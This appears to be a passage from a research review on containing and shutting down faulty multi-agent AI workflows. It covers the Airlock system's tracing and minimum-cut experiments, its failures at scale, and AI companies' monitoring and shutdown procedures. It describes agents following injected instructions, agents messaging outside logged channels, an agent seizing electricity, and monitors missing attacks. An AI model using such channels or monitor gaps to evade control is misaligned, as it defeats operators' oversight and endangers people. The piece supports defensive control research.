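The second row shows G-Safeguard's rule, which failed in 42 runs because other agents had already read the faulty output. Zhan and colleagues gave every strategy a correct alert, so the test does not measure how well G-Safeguard detects attacks.

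Tracing the contamination made the largest difference. Stopping everything downstream was just as safe as tracing, but it also stopped tasks that had never read the faulty output. The differences among the tracing methods are less clear than the medians suggest. When Zhan and colleagues compared the optimised cut with full quarantine run by run, the cut kept an average of only 4.3 percentage points more work. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.8 points less to 10.6 points more, so the true difference could be zero.

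The greedy variant did as well as the optimised cut because each contaminated branch usually had only one or two places to cut it. This result may not hold in deployments with many parallel routes, where greedy selection can fail badly. On workflows as small as those tested, the exact cut is so quick to compute that greedy selection saves no useful time.

Under dense spread, where contaminated tasks kept acting and starting new tasks, the optimised cut preserved more work than full quarantine. Both settings of Airlock were clean in all ten runs of one workflow, but full quarantine preserved 54% of the at-risk work, while the optimised cut preserved 100%. Zhan and colleagues attribute this advantage to the selective controls as a whole, including the finer switches. They did not test the greedy variant under these conditions, so the result does not show that an exact minimum cut was necessary.

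This result may not extend to other workflows either. In 1,860 paired simulations with various patterns of spread, the optimised cut kept 0.76 percentage points less work than full quarantine, although its share of clean runs was 0.91 points higher. An operator with a small deployment could reasonably start with full quarantine, which needs fewer than half as many control messages.

LangGraph can instead roll the whole workflow back to a state saved before the fault and run it again. The second attempt was clean in all 18 runs where the fault spread through agents' output, and the workflow eventually completed a median of 100% of the healthy work. But only 16% of that work survived without being redone. The second attempt also repeated 25 actions in the outside world, which is harmless for a lamp command but not for a payment.

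### Language models in a real building

The workers in these workflows followed fixed plans. Zhan and colleagues also ran 161 tests in which language models prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar, using real lamps. They ran two models on their own machines and also tested three commercial models and one mixture of models. In some runs they introduced a fault by corrupting one booking, and the model that read it adopted the error every time.

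Without containment, the runs that used a single model produced 135 wrong lamp commands and room announcements after the alert. With either setting of Airlock, they produced none. When the error affected all the meeting rooms, full quarantine silenced the assistant that handled questions about the schedule, so it answered none of the six. The optimised cut revoked only the permissions for protected actions, and the assistant correctly answered all but the one about the room with the corrupted booking.

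The lamps also allowed a check on complete mediation. A separate recorder registered 1,870 changes of lamp state, and every one matched a command in Airlock's logs. None of the 704 lamp commands that Airlock held changed a lamp. This is good evidence that the agents had no way to control these lamps except through Airlock, but a deployment with hundreds of tools would need the same check for each tool.

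### Estimating the work that a shutdown stops

An optimised cut minimises estimated cost, so it preserves healthy work only as well as the estimates reflect what operators would lose. Zhan and colleagues compared their estimates with the work actually lost in 172 runs and found a *rank correlation* of 0.13. The correlation would be 1 if estimated cost and lost work put the runs in the same order, and near 0 if the two orders were unrelated.

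One reason for the low figure is that most runs lost nothing, which left little to predict. The rule of thumb was also clearly flawed, because it estimated the loss from a revocation by counting only the healthy tasks running at that moment. It predicted almost no loss from revoking the permission of an agent that was idle between tasks, even if the plan had ten more tasks for that agent. It predicted equally little loss from holding a scheduled action when the task that had scheduled it was already finished.

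A revised estimate based the loss from each revocation on the work the agent could still be expected to do within its remaining resource allowance. The correlation rose to 0.7. The 527 revocations with the lowest estimated loss had stopped no healthy tasks, while 72 with an estimated loss above 1 accounted for 110 of the 115 lost tasks. Zhan and colleagues calculated this from runs they had already completed, and have not shown how much work the revised estimate would save if the coordinator used it to choose switches.

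Even a good estimate of interrupted tasks can leave out what happens after the shutdown. Perez imagines an agent that diverts a country's electricity to its own computation, which takes the country's desalination plants offline. Halting the agent does not restart the plants, and people may have no other drinking water for days. The harm from such a shutdown depends on how long recovery takes and whether someone has prepared a substitute. Two switches that stop the same number of tasks can differ greatly in the harm they cause if one applies a hold that operators can lift within a second and the other revokes a credential that takes a day to replace.

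Tracing can also overstate how much has to stop, because Airlock treats everything a task read as used unless the task declares otherwise. In a trial with three coding agents revising a document, three pieces of outdated text led the system to mark 11 of 22 entries on a shared board as contaminated. It also kept the incident open when an agent read the outdated text to correct it. Zhan and colleagues suggest letting people certify repaired work as safe.

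Logging slows handoffs between agents even when nothing goes wrong. Passing a task from one agent to another took 165 to 836 milliseconds, compared with 7 to 50 milliseconds in a version of Google's A2A toolkit. Complete workflows still finished within 8.5% of their time on A2A, because the agents spent most of the time on other work.

### Where Airlock fails

Airlock is designed for faults, including agents that follow injected instructions, but not for agents that adapt to evade it. An agent that could communicate outside the logged channels would break the assumption of complete mediation, and the coordinator would not know which tasks that agent had influenced. This is a practical concern because the agents in the July 2026 incident improvised a message board with credentials they legitimately held.

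The system also has to locate the source of the fault. In 36 tests, Zhan and colleagues gave the coordinator only one visible symptom and let it start from its best guess at the source. It always picked the task that showed the symptom, but the true source was further upstream. Containment was still clean in 27 runs, because everything harmful lay downstream of the symptom. The other nine runs used a workflow in which the original plan was corrupt. Other branches had received the same plan, so containment was not clean in any of those runs.

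With an artificial four-second delay on commands, the optimised cut did not leak in any run, although the median time to confirmation rose to 6.2 seconds. A version that ignored deadlines leaked in one run out of 12 because it relied on a switch that took effect after the harmful action.

The most serious failure came when Zhan and colleagues ran a larger workflow, with 63 agents on 16, 32 or 63 simulated sites spread over two computers. Only one of the 22 runs was clean, and it was one of the six with 16 sites. No run reached the confirmation step. Computing the cut was as fast as before, but a single coordinator had to read every site's log, and with 63 sites it typically fell 52 to 91 seconds behind. As a result, agents took harmful actions before the coordinator identified those agents as contaminated.

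Airlock did at least detect that its information was incomplete, so it never declared a run contained and lifted no holds early. Zhan and colleagues' simulator had predicted that every run with 32 sites would be clean, because it assumed that the coordinator sees each log entry immediately. None of the ten real runs was clean. A containment plan that works in simulation can therefore fail because information arrives late, even if the optimisation is exact. Zhan and colleagues suggest dividing the logs among several coordinators but have not tested this.

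### Shutdown procedures at AI companies

AI companies' published procedures are much slower. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the system the company introduced after the July incident. Detectors monitor a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting concerning activity. If the activity probably breached a critical security boundary, the alert pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

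Up to an hour may therefore pass between the first sign and the pause. In the smart-home service, the agents would have sent all 13 preventable lamp commands by then. A pause within an hour may still stop a slower attack. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports OpenAI's own retrospective estimate that the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

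The rule that the teams must pause unless they can rule out a real problem puts safety ahead of avoiding lost work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors. A faster procedure would have to leave people out of the decision, so a false alarm would stop legitimate work before anyone had checked the alarm. Axios quotes OpenAI's goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems*, the company told two members of Congress in a letter that its engineers were still developing such capabilities.

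OpenAI responded to the incident in much the same order as Airlock, but by hand and over weeks. It first paused all runs of its frontier models in research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way to execute code, then examined each workload to decide whether it could resume. By August 18, a significant number of workloads for its Astra model were still waiting for stronger protection. When a model built for long tasks caused problems in limited internal use, OpenAI similarly paused access, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under monitoring.

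Anthropic's published work concentrates on detection, according to Axios. Its monitoring can flag suspicious behaviour, delay risky actions and alert staff. In a report on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, the company tested the monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. An undetected attack never triggers a shutdown, so the choice of switches would make no difference for those attacks.

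Some vendors now sell shutdown switches. Salesforce's MuleSoft offers one that can stop a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and that blocks the credentials the agent needs. If each level contains the ones below it, the switches are nested, which makes a minimum cut easy to compute. MuleSoft says the shutdown order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but Axios cites no independent test of this.

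### Adding a budget to a live shutdown

Zhan and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Khan do not set a budget for the shutdowns. Airlock always carries out full separation, so its results show only that a live minimum cut can work on small systems, not how well a defender would do if the budget covered only part of the cut.

The budget would conflict with Airlock's rule for releasing holds. In the example with the code runner, the message queue and the ticketing tool, Airlock would hold all three and then find that the minimum cut needs all three. A defender who can keep only two off has to release one. Airlock's rule forbids this, because releasing any of the three would reopen a route to a critical resource.

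One solution would be to decide first which resources to stop protecting. Solving the budgeted reach problem on the live graph identifies the code runner and the message queue as the two components to keep off. The coordinator could then remove the payment service from its list of protected resources and release the ticketing tool. The proof would still apply to the customer database, the file backup and the deployment pipeline, as long as the graph included any routes to them through the payment service.

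The defender would also have to decide what the budget measures. If it limits lost work, holding everything for half a second uses very little of it. If it limits the number of actions staff can take, holding everything may exceed the budget before the optimisation begins, unless a single command can do it. Because the agents may start new tasks after the first cut, a defender who uses the whole budget at once cannot close the routes those tasks open.
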